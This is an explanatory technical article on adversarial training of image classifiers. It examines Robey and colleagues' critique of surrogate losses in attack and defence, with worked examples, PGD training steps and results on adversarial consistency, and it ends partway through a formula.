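# Adversarial training as a non-zero-sum game and the critique of surrogate losses

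## What is adversarial training, and why is it called a zero-sum game?

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning classifier to keep giving the right answer when someone has tampered slightly with its input. The training program alters each example, within a small fixed limit, to make the classifier do as badly as possible, then adjusts the classifier to cope with the altered version. Researchers usually describe this as a zero-sum game between an attacker, who picks the alterations, and a defender, who picks the classifier, because whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this account goes wrong when researchers turn it into a working algorithm.

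### Scores, errors and losses

A K-class classifier takes an input x, such as an image, and computes K scores, one per class. These scores are called logits and written f(x), and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. A neural network computes the logits through a long series of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable weights, together written θ. The most direct measure of failure is the classification error, or 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the predicted class differs from the true label y and 0 otherwise.

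Hardly anybody trains a neural network on that measure directly, because networks learn by gradient descent. The training program works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a three-class classifier gives the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 to an image of the first class. The error is 0, and it is still 0 if a small change in the weights raises the first logit to 2.01. A wrong prediction likewise stays wrong if the change is small enough. As the weights vary, the 0-1 loss stays constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists, as *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) points out, and gradient descent has no direction to follow. Methods that don't use gradients do not solve the problem in general either. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*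 (2021) notes that minimising the 0-1 loss on a training set is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known) even for linear prediction rules.

Practitioners therefore optimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. For neural networks this is usually cross-entropy. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials turns the logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. In the example that probability is 0.659 and the cross-entropy is 0.417. After the nudge the cross-entropy falls to 0.414. The change is small, but it shows that the loss has a slope gradient descent can use.

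Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is also an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. When a classifier gets an input wrong, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2 (about 0.69) and the scaled loss is at least 1. Making the average loss small enough therefore forces the error rate down too. Decades of theory support this approach for ordinary training.

### Adversarial examples and the budget

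In 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that an imperceptible but carefully computed change to an image could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction, and called such images "adversarial examples". In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described a fast way to produce these examples from a single gradient, and trained a network on them.

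The definition needs to limit how much an attacker can change the input, because otherwise the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The change is called the perturbation η, and the largest size allowed for it is the budget ε. For an input x, x + η is an adversarial example if η is within the budget and the classifier gets x right but x + η wrong.

Most experiments in this literature use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so it consists of 3,072 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Researchers usually measure a perturbation by its ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single number, and the maximum they allow, called the budget, is usually 8/255. Since image files store 256 levels of brightness, each value can move by at most eight levels,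 about 3 per cent of the range, but all the values can move at once, each independently up or down. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) describes this budget as aggressive and slightly perceptible.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a large network on CIFAR-10 in the normal way. It classified 95.2 per cent of the 10,000 test images correctly, but only 3.5 per cent under a 20-step attack within the same budget.

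### The ideal game and the one people play

Write ŷ(x) for the predicted class, and 1{…} for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. The problem that a defender would like to solve is

min over θ of E [ max over ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε of 1{ŷ(x + η) ≠ y} ]

For a given input and setting of the weights, the inner maximum is 1 if any allowed perturbation fools the classifier, and 0 otherwise. The E averages this over inputs and their labels. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, so the whole expression equals the smallest share of inputs on which an attacker can force a mistake, across all choices of weights.

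The defender chooses one set of weights θ for all inputs. The attacker sees those weights and chooses a separate perturbation η for each input. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, define a zero-sum game as one with a single payoff function, which is one player's gain and the other's loss. Here the payoff is the misclassification rate, so the attacker gains equally from any wrong label, of which each CIFAR-10 image has nine.

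Real attackers may prefer some mistakes to others. *Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) describes an attacker on road signs who benefits more from turning "stop" into "yield" than from turning "no turn left" into "right turn only". Some mistakes would then hurt the defender without helping the attacker much, so the game would no longer be zero-sum. The dispute over surrogate losses is separate, because both sides agree that the attacker wants only misclassification.

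The ideal game has the flatness problem twice over. The 0-1 loss has no useful gradient in the weights, and none in the perturbation either, so neither player can improve by gradient steps. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, add that minimising this worst-case loss is NP-hard in general even when ε is zero. Mądry and colleagues used the obvious remedy and put a smooth loss where the classification error had been:

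min over θ of E [ max over ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε of CE(f(x + η), y) ]

CE is the cross-entropy. This is still a zero-sum game because the attacker maximizes the same function that the network minimizes, but that function is now cross-entropy instead of the number of mistakes. Mądry and colleagues gave a good reason to want a low value. If the loss is small at every allowed perturbation, then none of them fools the network. Zhang and colleagues were more cautious, noting that the surrogate objective is an upper bound on the robust error that may not be tight.

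### One training step

The inner maximum still has no formula, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, increases the loss when used for an attack. In the CIFAR-10 setting, with ten steps of size 2/255, one round of training goes as follows.

1. Start. Take a training image x and add a random perturbation, each of its 3,072 entries drawn from between −8/255 and +8/255.
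2. Gradient step on the input. Hold the weights still and compute the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Projection. Wherever the total perturbation now exceeds the budget, cut it back to the limit, and keep every value of the image between 0 and 1. Repeat the gradient step and the projection until ten steps are done.
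4. Update of the weights. Hold the perturbed image still, compute the gradient of its cross-entropy with respect to θ, and take an ordinary step of gradient descent.

Suppose the perturbation of a single colour value starts at +5/255 and the sign of its gradient stays positive. The perturbation goes to +7/255, then to +9/255, which the projection cuts back to +8/255, and it stays there unless the sign flips. Ten steps cover 20/255 in total, enough to cross the whole permitted interval. In practice, the program handles a batch of images at a time. Training takes longer because every update of the weights now requires ten extra gradient computations. Zhang and colleagues put the slowdown at more than tenfold compared with normal training.

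The last step treats η as fixed, even though the attacker would have chosen a different perturbation for different weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as a maximum. Under smoothness conditions, the gradient of the defender's loss at the attacker's best perturbation gives a direction for changing the weights that also lowers the worst-case loss. These conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, because the loss has kinks and the attacker finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

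They also checked whether PGD finds good maxima. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images, and the final loss values were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. However, the loss they measured was cross-entropy, which can be high even when the model classifies the image correctly.

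The method worked far better than earlier ones. When trained with seven PGD steps, the large network had 87.3 per cent accuracy on clean images and 45.8 per cent under the 20-step attack, compared with 3.5 per cent under the same attack after ordinary training. Robustness depended heavily on the quality of the inner attack. When trained against a single-step attack, the same network had 95.1 per cent accuracy under that attack but 0.0 per cent under PGD.

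The recipe has changed little since. In *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train on CIFAR-10 with ten PGD steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses the same settings with a random start.

### Leader and follower

The order of "min" and "max" in these formulas is also the order of play. The defender commits to a classifier, and the attacker looks at it and responds. Jin and colleagues stress that the order matters in games of this kind. In one of their examples, one player chooses a number a to make sin(a + b) small, while the other chooses b to make it large. Whoever goes second can give a + b any value, so the result is 1 if the minimiser goes first and −1 if the maximiser does.

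Going first in a zero-sum game is therefore never an advantage. The defender still goes first because a classifier's weights are fixed before deployment, and a cautious designer assumes that the attacker can study them. A defence that works in this order also works in any order more favourable to the defender.

Games with a fixed order have a general form, the bilevel problem: an optimisation problem whose constraint is that another variable solves a second optimisation problem. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, traces the idea to Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model of two competing firms, in which a dominant firm, the leader, sets its output in anticipation of how the smaller one, the follower, will react. For adversarial training it looks like this:

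min over θ of E [ D(θ, η★) ], where η★ maximises A(θ, η) over ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε

D is the loss the defender minimises, and A is the objective the attacker maximises. If D and A are the same function, the problem is the original minimax game. In *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used this bi-level form to study fast single-step training, and saw its advantage as the freedom to make D and A different.

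Giving the attacker and defender separate objectives creates two problems. First, Salas warns that a bilevel problem is ambiguous when the follower, here the attacker, has several equally good replies. This is harmless when the objective is shared, because replies that tie for the attacker also tie for the defender. But it can matter when an attacker maximizes only the 0-1 loss, since all perturbations that fool the classifier are then equally good for the attacker, although their cross-entropies may be far apart. Second, the shortcut from Danskin's theorem no longer applies, so the defender's exact gradient has an additional term for how the attacker's reply shifts as the weights change.

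### The objection of 2023

Alexander Robey, Fabian Latorre, George Pappas, Hamed Hassani and Volkan Cevher posted their paper in June 2023. It appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024 and is a chapter of Robey (2024), *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Pennsylvania.

Robey and colleagues accept the surrogate for the defender, because lowering an upper bound on the error limits the error itself, but they reject it for the attacker, because raising the bound need not raise the error. The perturbation with the highest cross-entropy may therefore fail to cause a mistake, and training on such perturbations does not guarantee robustness. They conclude that the two players must have different objectives. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, while the attacker maximises the amount by which the logit of some wrong class exceeds that of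 the correct one, which makes the game non-zero-sum and bilevel. They also argue that using the same surrogate for both players causes robust overfitting, a decline in robust test accuracy late in training, and leads common attacks to overestimate how robust classifiers are.

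## Why can an attack that maximises cross-entropy miss an adversarial example?

A classifier makes a mistake when any wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one, but cross-entropy depends on how all the wrong classes compare with the correct one. A perturbation that brings several wrong classes almost level with the correct class can therefore produce a higher cross-entropy than one that moves a single wrong class slightly ahead. An attack that maximises cross-entropy will then choose the first perturbation over the second, even though only the second causes a mistake.

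### The argument from the upper bound

Robey and colleagues call this "Limitation I: Weak attackers" and derive it from an inequality. Let η★ be the allowed perturbation with the highest surrogate loss, and let ℓ be a surrogate that is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, such as cross-entropy divided by ln 2. Then

1{ŷ(x + η★) ≠ y} ≤ max over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + η), y)

The left side is 1 if the attack has caused a mistake and 0 if it hasn't. The right side is the highest loss the attacker can achieve. If the right side is below 1, the left side must be 0, but if the right side is large, the left side can be either 0 or 1. Robey and colleagues conclude that the attack can fail to produce an adversarial example "even at optimality", meaning even if the attacker finds the exact maximum.

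Limitation I is therefore separate from the difficulty gradient attacks have in finding a maximum. In *A message to the AC*, a set of draft replies to conference reviewers, Robey and colleagues agree that nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a neural network, whether the objective is cross-entropy or their own margin. They object to cross-entropy because even an exact solution could miss an adversarial example.

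The inequality shows only that being an upper bound on the error does not make a loss a good target for an attacker. Some upper bounds are good targets, including the hinge loss, which Robey and colleagues list beside cross-entropy as a common surrogate. In one standard multiclass form, the hinge loss equals 1 plus the largest lead of any wrong class over the correct one, or 0 if that sum is negative. It is an upper bound on the error because every mistake has a loss above 1. Since correct predictions have a loss of at most 1, an attacker who maximises it exactly will find an adversarial example whenever one exists. Whether this works for another loss depends on how that loss ranks the perturbations, and only an example can show that cross-entropy ranks them wrongly.

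### Two outputs side by side

One of the reviewers thought it "a bit exaggerated" to call surrogate losses fundamentally flawed. The draft replies answer with a comparison that became Example 1 of the published paper. There are K classes, the first is correct, and the attacker has a choice between two outputs:

A: (1/K + ε, 1/K − ε, 1/K, …, 1/K)

B: (1/2 − ε, 1/2 + ε, 0, …, 0)

Here ε is a small offset, not the perturbation budget. With ten classes and ε = 0.01, output A gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. Output B gives the correct class 0.49, one wrong class 0.51 and the other eight 0.

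The draft calls these vectors logits, but the calculation treats them as probabilities. Each adds up to 1, and the cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the first entry. That makes 2.21 for A and 0.71 for B. The classifier is right in A and wrong in B, so an attacker who wants high cross-entropy takes the harmless output. (The draft had the two large entries of B the other way round, which made B a correct prediction too. The published version fixes the slip.)

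The difference comes from the eight classes at 0.10. None of them is more probable than the correct class, but together they hold 80 per cent of the probability. That leaves little for the correct class, and cross-entropy depends only on the correct class's probability.

Example 1 is rather weak evidence because it compares two outputs without giving a classifier or an input, so it doesn't show that small changes to the same image could produce both. To get from A to B, the probabilities of eight classes would have to fall from nearly equal to the correct class's to almost zero, while one other incorrect class stayed close to the correct class. Some classifier could behave like that near some image, but the example gives no reason to expect it.

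### A classifier on which the attack fails

Appendix D of the paper fills this gap with a linear classifier that takes two numbers and has three classes. Its logits are

f(x₁, x₂) = (−x₂, −x₁, x₁)

The input is (0, −1), so the logits are (1, 0, 0) and the classifier correctly predicts class 1. The perturbation budget is 0.8 in the ℓ2 norm (straight-line length), so the allowed perturbations fill a disc of that radius. A perturbation (η₁, η₂) changes the logits to (1 − η₂, −η₁, η₁). Raising η₂ lowers the correct class's logit, which reduces its margin over both wrong classes equally. Changing η₁ raises one wrong class's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount.

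The cross-entropy after the perturbation is

ln(1 + (e^η₁ + e^−η₁) · e^(η₂ − 1))

An attacker who maximises the loss should use the whole budget on η₂ and go to (0, 0.8). Robey and colleagues read this off a plot, and calculus confirms it. Along the edge of the disc, the logarithm of the term after the 1 changes with η₁ at the rate tanh η₁ − η₁/√(0.64 − η₁²). This is negative for positive η₁, because tanh η₁ is smaller than η₁ and the square root is smaller than 1. The loss is symmetric in η₁, so it falls on both sides of (0, 0.8).

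BETA, the attack that Robey and colleagues propose, maximises the negative margin M_j separately for each wrong class j. M_j is the logit of class j minus the logit of the correct class, so it is positive exactly when class j has the higher logit. For class 3 the negative margin is η₁ + η₂ − 1. On the disc this is largest when η₁ and η₂ are equal, at about (0.57, 0.57), where it equals 0.13. For class 2 the maximum is also 0.13, at about (−0.57, 0.57).

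| Perturbation | Logits | Probability of class 1 | Cross-entropy | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 0) | 0.576 | 0.551 | 1 (correct) |
| (0, 0.8), highest cross-entropy | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.379 | 0.970 | 1 (correct) |
| (0.57, 0.57), highest margin | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.399 | 0.920 | 3 (wrong) |

The correct class is slightly more probable at (0.57, 0.57), where the classifier is wrong, than at (0, 0.8), where it is right. At (0, 0.8) the other two classes split the remaining probability evenly, so neither is more probable than the correct class. At (0.57, 0.57) class 3 has most of the remaining probability, which makes it more probable than the correct class.

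Both perturbations are within the budget, so the cross-entropy attack does miss an adversarial example, but only under fairly particular conditions. The nearest mistake is 0.71 away from the input, just inside the budget of 0.8. With a budget above 1, the cross-entropy attack succeeds too, because it can push the correct logit below zero. The failure also depends on the budget being round. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the usual kind on CIFAR-10, the attacker can change both numbers by the full amount at once. Both attacks would then go to the same corners of a square and give the same result on this classifier.

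The following example doesn't depend on the choice of norm. Suppose the input is a single number, the attacker can move it by up to 1 in either direction, and the logits of four classes vary linearly with it. Moving the input up by 1 puts one wrong class ahead of the correct class by 0.1 and leaves the other two wrong classes behind by 5. Moving it down by 1 leaves those two behind by only 0.1 each and the first one behind by 5. The cross-entropy is 0.75 after the upward move, where the classifier is wrong, and 1.04 after the downward move, where it is right. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore moves the input down and misses the adversarial example.

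Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) found in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that several adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks behave almost linearly near a data point. The linear-classifier geometry of Appendix D could therefore arise in adversarially trained networks, the models whose robustness researchers most want to measure. Experiments are needed to show how often it does.

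### Which mistakes can the attack miss?

Some algebra narrows the possibilities. The correct class's probability is a fraction with the exponential of its logit on top. Dividing top and bottom by that exponential turns the cross-entropy into

CE = ln(1 + Σ exp(M_j)), with the sum taken over the K − 1 wrong classes

If the prediction is correct, no negative margin is above zero, so each exponential is at most 1 and the loss is at most ln K, which is 2.30 for ten classes. A wrong prediction has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69.

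An attack that reaches a cross-entropy above ln K has certainly found a mistake, and no mistake exists within the budget if the highest cross-entropy there is below ln 2. Maximising cross-entropy exactly can therefore miss an adversarial example only when the maximum lies between ln 2 and ln K. With ten classes, this means that the correct class still has a probability between 10 and 50 per cent at the attacker's chosen point. The two outputs in Example 1 have cross-entropies of 2.21 and 0.71, near ln 10 and ln 2, so the example is close to the worst case for ten classes.

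Robey and colleagues write that the surrogate loss can be "arbitrarily large" while the classification error is zero. For cross-entropy, this holds only if the number of classes also grows. The loss on a correctly classified example can't exceed 2.30 on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, or 6.91 on a data set with 1,000 classes.

The same identity limits how good a missed adversarial example can be. Let m be the largest negative margin at some perturbation. The sum in the formula is at least e^m, its largest term, and at most (K − 1)e^m. Now compare the perturbation with the highest margin anywhere in the budget, m_best, with the one that maximises cross-entropy, whose largest margin is m_CE. The loss of the cross-entropy maximiser is at least as high, so (K − 1)e^m_CE must be at least e^m_best. Taking logarithms gives

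m_CE ≥ m_best − ln(K − 1)

For ten classes, ln(K − 1) is 2.20. If any allowed perturbation puts a wrong class more than 2.20 ahead of the correct one, making it more than nine times as probable, the exact cross-entropy maximiser is also misclassified. The wrong class may be different, but this doesn't matter if the attacker only wants misclassification. The attack can miss adversarial examples in which the wrong class leads by a small margin. That margin is 0.13 in Appendix D, where the limit for three classes is 0.69, and 0.04 in Example 1.

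With two classes, the limit is ln 1 = 0 and Limitation I disappears. There is only one wrong class, so the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^M), which increases with the margin M. Maximising cross-entropy therefore gives the same perturbation as maximising the margin. This equivalence applies only to the attack, and training on a surrogate loss can still lack guarantees with two classes. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) notes that for some losses, no bound on the adversarial error can hold across all data distributions.

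### The size of the logits

A classifier's predictions depend only on the order of its logits, so multiplying them all by 2 doesn't change the set of adversarial examples. It also doubles every margin, so the best perturbation for the margin attack stays the same, but the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy can change.

In Appendix D, doubling the logits moves the point of highest cross-entropy from (0, 0.8) to about (0.48, 0.64), or to its mirror image on the left. At (0.48, 0.64) the doubled logits are (0.71, −0.95, 0.95). Class 3 has the largest, so the attack succeeds. The loss there is 0.899, compared with 0.850 at (0, 0.8). Any factor above about 1.35 is enough for the attack to succeed. As the factor grows, the cross-entropy maximiser approaches (0.57, 0.57), the point the margin attack finds.

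Cross-entropy adds up the exponentials of the margins, and exponentials exaggerate differences. When the margins are all close to zero, their exponentials are all close to 1, so two classes that score just below the correct one add more to the loss than one class that scores just above it. When the margins are large, the biggest exponential is much larger than the others, and the sum is close to its largest term. Multiplying the logits by s therefore reduces the most margin that the cross-entropy attack can lose, measured on the original scale, from ln(K − 1) to ln(K − 1)/s. Robey and colleagues do something similar in another appendix, where they replace the largest margin with the smooth expression (1/μ) ln Σ exp(μM_j). If the same perturbation is used for all the classes, this expression ranks perturbations exactly as cross-entropy does when μ is 1, and raising μ brings the ranking closer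 to that of the margin attack.

Limitation I therefore matters mainly for models with small logits. Two classifiers can make identical predictions on every input, and so be equally robust, yet the one with smaller logits can look more robust under a cross-entropy attack. Adversarial training plausibly makes logits smaller, because cross-entropy is very high for a confident mistake. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained got more than half of the attacked test images wrong, and when mistakes are that common, training tends to discourage confidence. A tester who suspects this problem can multiply the logits by a constant before computing the loss, or use the margin instead of cross-entropy.

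Small logits can put the maximum in the wrong place, but the constant shouldn't be too big either, because very large logits can make the maximum impossible to find. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input is a sum of the gradients of the negative margins, each weighted by the probability of its wrong class. If the logits were (200, 0, 0), each wrong class would have a probability of around 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow.

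*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a case in which the size of the gradient weakened a cross-entropy attack. In the published evaluation of one defence, at a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32 per cent with a margin loss. The implementation had left out the usual step of keeping only the sign of the gradient, so the length of each move depended on the gradient's size, which varied by several orders of magnitude for cross-entropy but by no more than about one for the margin loss. The paper attributes the margin loss's apparent superiority to this omission, although the gap looks like strong confirmation of Limitation I.

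### Misses that come from the search

Limitation I concerns the point with the highest loss, but an attack also passes through other points on its way there. The general PGD procedure set out by Gowal and colleagues checks the prediction at every step and keeps any perturbation that causes a mistake, so a cross-entropy attack can succeed even if its final point is classified correctly. Suppose an attack on the classifier of Appendix D, with its original logits, starts from the perturbation (0.5, 0) and follows the gradient in small steps. It reaches the edge of the disc near (0.70, 0.38), where class 3 is ahead, and then slides along the edge to (0, 0.8), where class 1 is ahead again. A program that returns only the final point would miss the adversarial example that checking each step would find. The standard training loop uses the final point, so Limitation I may matter more in training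 than in a test that checks every step.

An attack can also miss an adversarial example when its objective ranks the perturbations perfectly. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that has three classes and a one-number input. The attack maximises the largest negative margin, which has a peak at each end of the permitted interval. Only the higher peak is a misclassification. An attack that starts on the wrong side of the input climbs the lower peak and stays there. With two random starts, it succeeds 75 per cent of the time. Their remedy, MultiTargeted, runs a separate search for each wrong class. For a linear classifier, each search maximises a linear function, so it can't get stuck on a lower peak.

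Gowal and colleagues then repeated the test a million times with random three-class linear classifiers. When an adversarial example existed, MultiTargeted always found one, while the ordinary attack with two random starts found one 96.16 per cent of the time. The ordinary attack's success rate was 92.39 per cent when only one of the two wrong classes was within reach.

This makes experiments on Limitation I harder to interpret. BETA replaces the cross-entropy of a standard PGD attack with the margin, but it also searches for each wrong class separately. If it finds more mistakes, the separate searches may be the reason. Gowal and colleagues report that when an attack does not target the classes separately, cross-entropy and the margin loss perform equally well on most models, with the margin loss slightly better in some cases.

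## Does training on a surrogate loss give up every guarantee of robustness?

Training on cross-entropy keeps one guarantee in theory. If training could find the exact perturbation that maximizes cross-entropy, a low loss would limit the share of examples on which an attacker can force a mistake. Standard adversarial training doesn't generally have the stronger guarantee that the lowest achievable loss brings the lowest achievable error, and neither does the version that Robey and colleagues propose.

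### The claim

In "Limitation II: Ineffective defenders", Robey and colleagues write that training on the perturbations of a cross-entropy attack "does not guarantee any improvement in robustness". In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that the surrogate relaxation "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers".

Training on a surrogate loss does not give up every guarantee, because training and testing have different requirements. A tester needs the attack to find real mistakes, since every miss makes the classifier look more robust than it is. A defender needs only an upper bound on the worst-case error. The highest surrogate loss within the perturbation budget is such a bound, whether or not the perturbation that reaches it fools the classifier.

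### A chain of bounds

Take a single example, and let η_M be the allowed perturbation with the largest negative margin for any wrong class. Let η_CE be the one with the highest cross-entropy. If both searches are exact, then

worst-case error ≤ CE(η_M) / ln 2 ≤ CE(η_CE) / ln 2

If any allowed perturbation causes a mistake, η_M causes one too, because it has the largest margin. The cross-entropy at a mistake is at least ln 2, which gives the first inequality. The second holds because no allowed perturbation has a higher cross-entropy than η_CE.

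The first inequality can fail without the division by ln 2. On the linear classifier of Appendix D, the margin attack causes a mistake at a cross-entropy of 0.920, which is less than 1. After the division, the three quantities for that example are 1, 1.33 and 1.40. The cross-entropy attack does not cause a mistake, but the defender's loss is still 1.40.

Averaged over many examples, the left side becomes the robust error, the share of examples on which an attacker can force a mistake. The middle becomes the objective that Robey and colleagues propose, and the right side becomes the standard objective. The standard objective therefore puts an upper limit on the robust error. If the average worst-case cross-entropy on a set of images is 0.069, an attacker can cause mistakes on at most 10 per cent of them.

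The new objective gives a tighter limit, and some algebra shows how much tighter. Let m be the largest negative margin within the budget. The same limits on the sum of exponentials as before put the cross-entropy at ln(1 + e^m) or more for η_M, and at ln(1 + (K − 1)e^m) or less for η_CE. The second logarithm is never more than K − 1 times the first, so

new objective ≤ standard objective ≤ (K − 1) × new objective

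With ten classes, the standard objective can be up to nine times as large as the tighter bound, which is a big gap if the aim is a useful numerical bound. But any sequence of classifiers that drives one objective to zero also drives the other to zero. The classifier that minimises the tighter bound could also still make more mistakes than the one that minimises the looser bound.

Limitation II is correct that the surrogate loss can fall without the error falling. Suppose every example starts with a worst-case cross-entropy of 0.5. No attack succeeds, because a misclassified example has a loss of at least 0.69. If training then lowers the loss to zero on 91 per cent of the examples and lets it rise to 5 on the other 9 per cent, the average loss falls to 0.45 while the robust error rises from 0 to 9 per cent. This can happen with any surrogate, including cross-entropy in ordinary training and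 in the new objective. The bound also gives no information once the average loss exceeds 0.69.

Robey and colleagues add that robust overfitting "should not be surprising" in view of Limitation II. The chain doesn't support this. It applies only to the examples being averaged, so a low training loss limits mistakes on the training set. Robust overfitting shows up on test images, so it can occur even while the bound on the training set holds.

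### Approximate attacks

In practice the searches are inexact. PGD returns a perturbation whose loss is below the maximum by an unknown amount, so the computed loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case error. BETA has the same problem. If its search returns a harmless perturbation when a harmful one exists, the cross-entropy there can be close to zero while the worst-case error is 1.

The gap can be very large. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained against a single-step attack lost all its accuracy under PGD.

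Adversarial training as people run it therefore does lose the guarantees, but the cause is the inexact search, not the surrogate. Some methods avoid the problem while keeping cross-entropy. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) cites work by Wong and Kolter and by Raghunathan and colleagues that derives upper bounds on a network's worst-case loss. Minimising such a bound restores the guarantee, although the bound may be loose.

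### The stronger guarantee in ordinary classification

Sometimes no classifier can reach a low loss, for example because the labels are noisy or the attacker's budget is large enough to make the classes overlap. The defender then wants to know whether the robust error approaches its lowest possible value as the loss approaches its own. If it does, the loss is called adversarially consistent. Consistency is the same property without an attacker.

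Most of the theory covers two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Let s be the logit of class +1 minus the logit of class −1, so the model predicts +1 when s is positive. Cross-entropy then becomes the logistic loss φ(ys), where φ(t) = ln(1 + e^−t). The function φ is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

Without an attacker, one can study each input separately. Suppose 70 per cent of the examples at some input have the label +1. The expected loss is 0.7φ(s) + 0.3φ(−s), which is lowest at s = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Since this s is positive, minimising the loss gives the more common label. A loss is calibrated if minimising it gives the more common label for every split of the labels.

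*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui et al., 2022) restates classic results from Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), among others. In ordinary classification, a convex loss that is differentiable at zero is calibrated exactly when its slope there is negative, and calibration is equivalent to consistency. The logistic loss has a slope of −1/2 at zero, so it is calibrated.

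Other results concern how quickly the error is guaranteed to fall as the surrogate loss falls. For the hinge loss, the surplus error (the amount above the lowest possible) is never more than the surplus loss. The guarantee is weaker for smooth convex losses such as the logistic. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* cites a theorem that they achieve at best a square-root rate, so cutting the surplus loss to a hundredth cuts the guaranteed surplus error only to a tenth.

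Robey and colleagues cite the 2006 paper to justify training the defender on cross-entropy, and say that their formulation preserves the guarantees of surrogate minimisation. This is true only if the surrogate loss remains consistent when an attacker perturbs the inputs.

### What the attacker changes

With an attacker, the loss at an input depends on the scores throughout the surrounding region. The regions around neighbouring inputs overlap, so nobody can choose the best score for each input separately. Calibration is therefore no longer sufficient for consistency, though it is still necessary.

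Bao and colleagues proved that no convex loss is calibrated for the adversarial error of linear classifiers whose weight vector has length 1, under Euclidean perturbations. When the two labels are about equally likely, a convex loss favours scores near zero, where a small perturbation can flip the prediction. In one illustration, a classifier fitted with a convex hinge loss left 10.4 per cent of the examples vulnerable, compared with 1.2 per cent for a non-convex ramp loss.

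The same paper originally stated that calibrated losses are also consistent. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, proved this wrong. For linear classifiers, and without assumptions about the data, no continuous margin-based loss is adversarially consistent, whether convex or not. Their simulations show the size of the effect in two cases:

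- The inputs lie on a circle and some labels are noisy. The best linear classifier has a robust error of 0.500, while minimising the hinge, ramp or logistic loss leads to about 0.526.
- The inputs lie on two line segments that a linear classifier can separate with no robust error at all. Four common losses lead to errors of between 7.0 and 7.8 per cent.

The second result is less alarming than it looks because it depends on the fixed length of the weights. The classifier can't scale up its scores, so these losses can't approach zero, and the bound from the chain is of little use.

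Bao and colleagues withdrew the statement about consistency in a corrigendum but kept the result that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models. Awasthi and colleagues extended that result to further classes of functions, including one-layer neural networks. Robey and colleagues incorrectly describe this work as a challenge to the result, which they attribute to both Bao and Meunier, although the paper by Meunier and colleagues did not appear until a year later.

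Results for linear classifiers may not carry over to neural networks, which are far more flexible. Meunier and colleagues allowed practically any function and found that convex losses still fail to be calibrated, and hence to be consistent. They also objected to the earlier papers' definition of a mistake, under which a score of exactly zero was wrong for both labels. With that definition, no convex loss would be consistent even without an attacker. If the labels at an input are evenly split, the best score for a convex loss is zero, which would count as 100 per cent error even though 50 per cent is achievable.

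If some classifier has zero robust error on the data, every loss that is calibrated in the ordinary sense is also adversarially consistent for that data.

### The exact condition, and a counterexample

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found the exact dividing line. They again allowed practically any function, and assumed that the loss φ is continuous, never increases and tends to zero for large scores. Such a loss is adversarially consistent for all data distributions if and only if

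the lowest value of ½φ(t) + ½φ(−t) over all t is less than φ(0)

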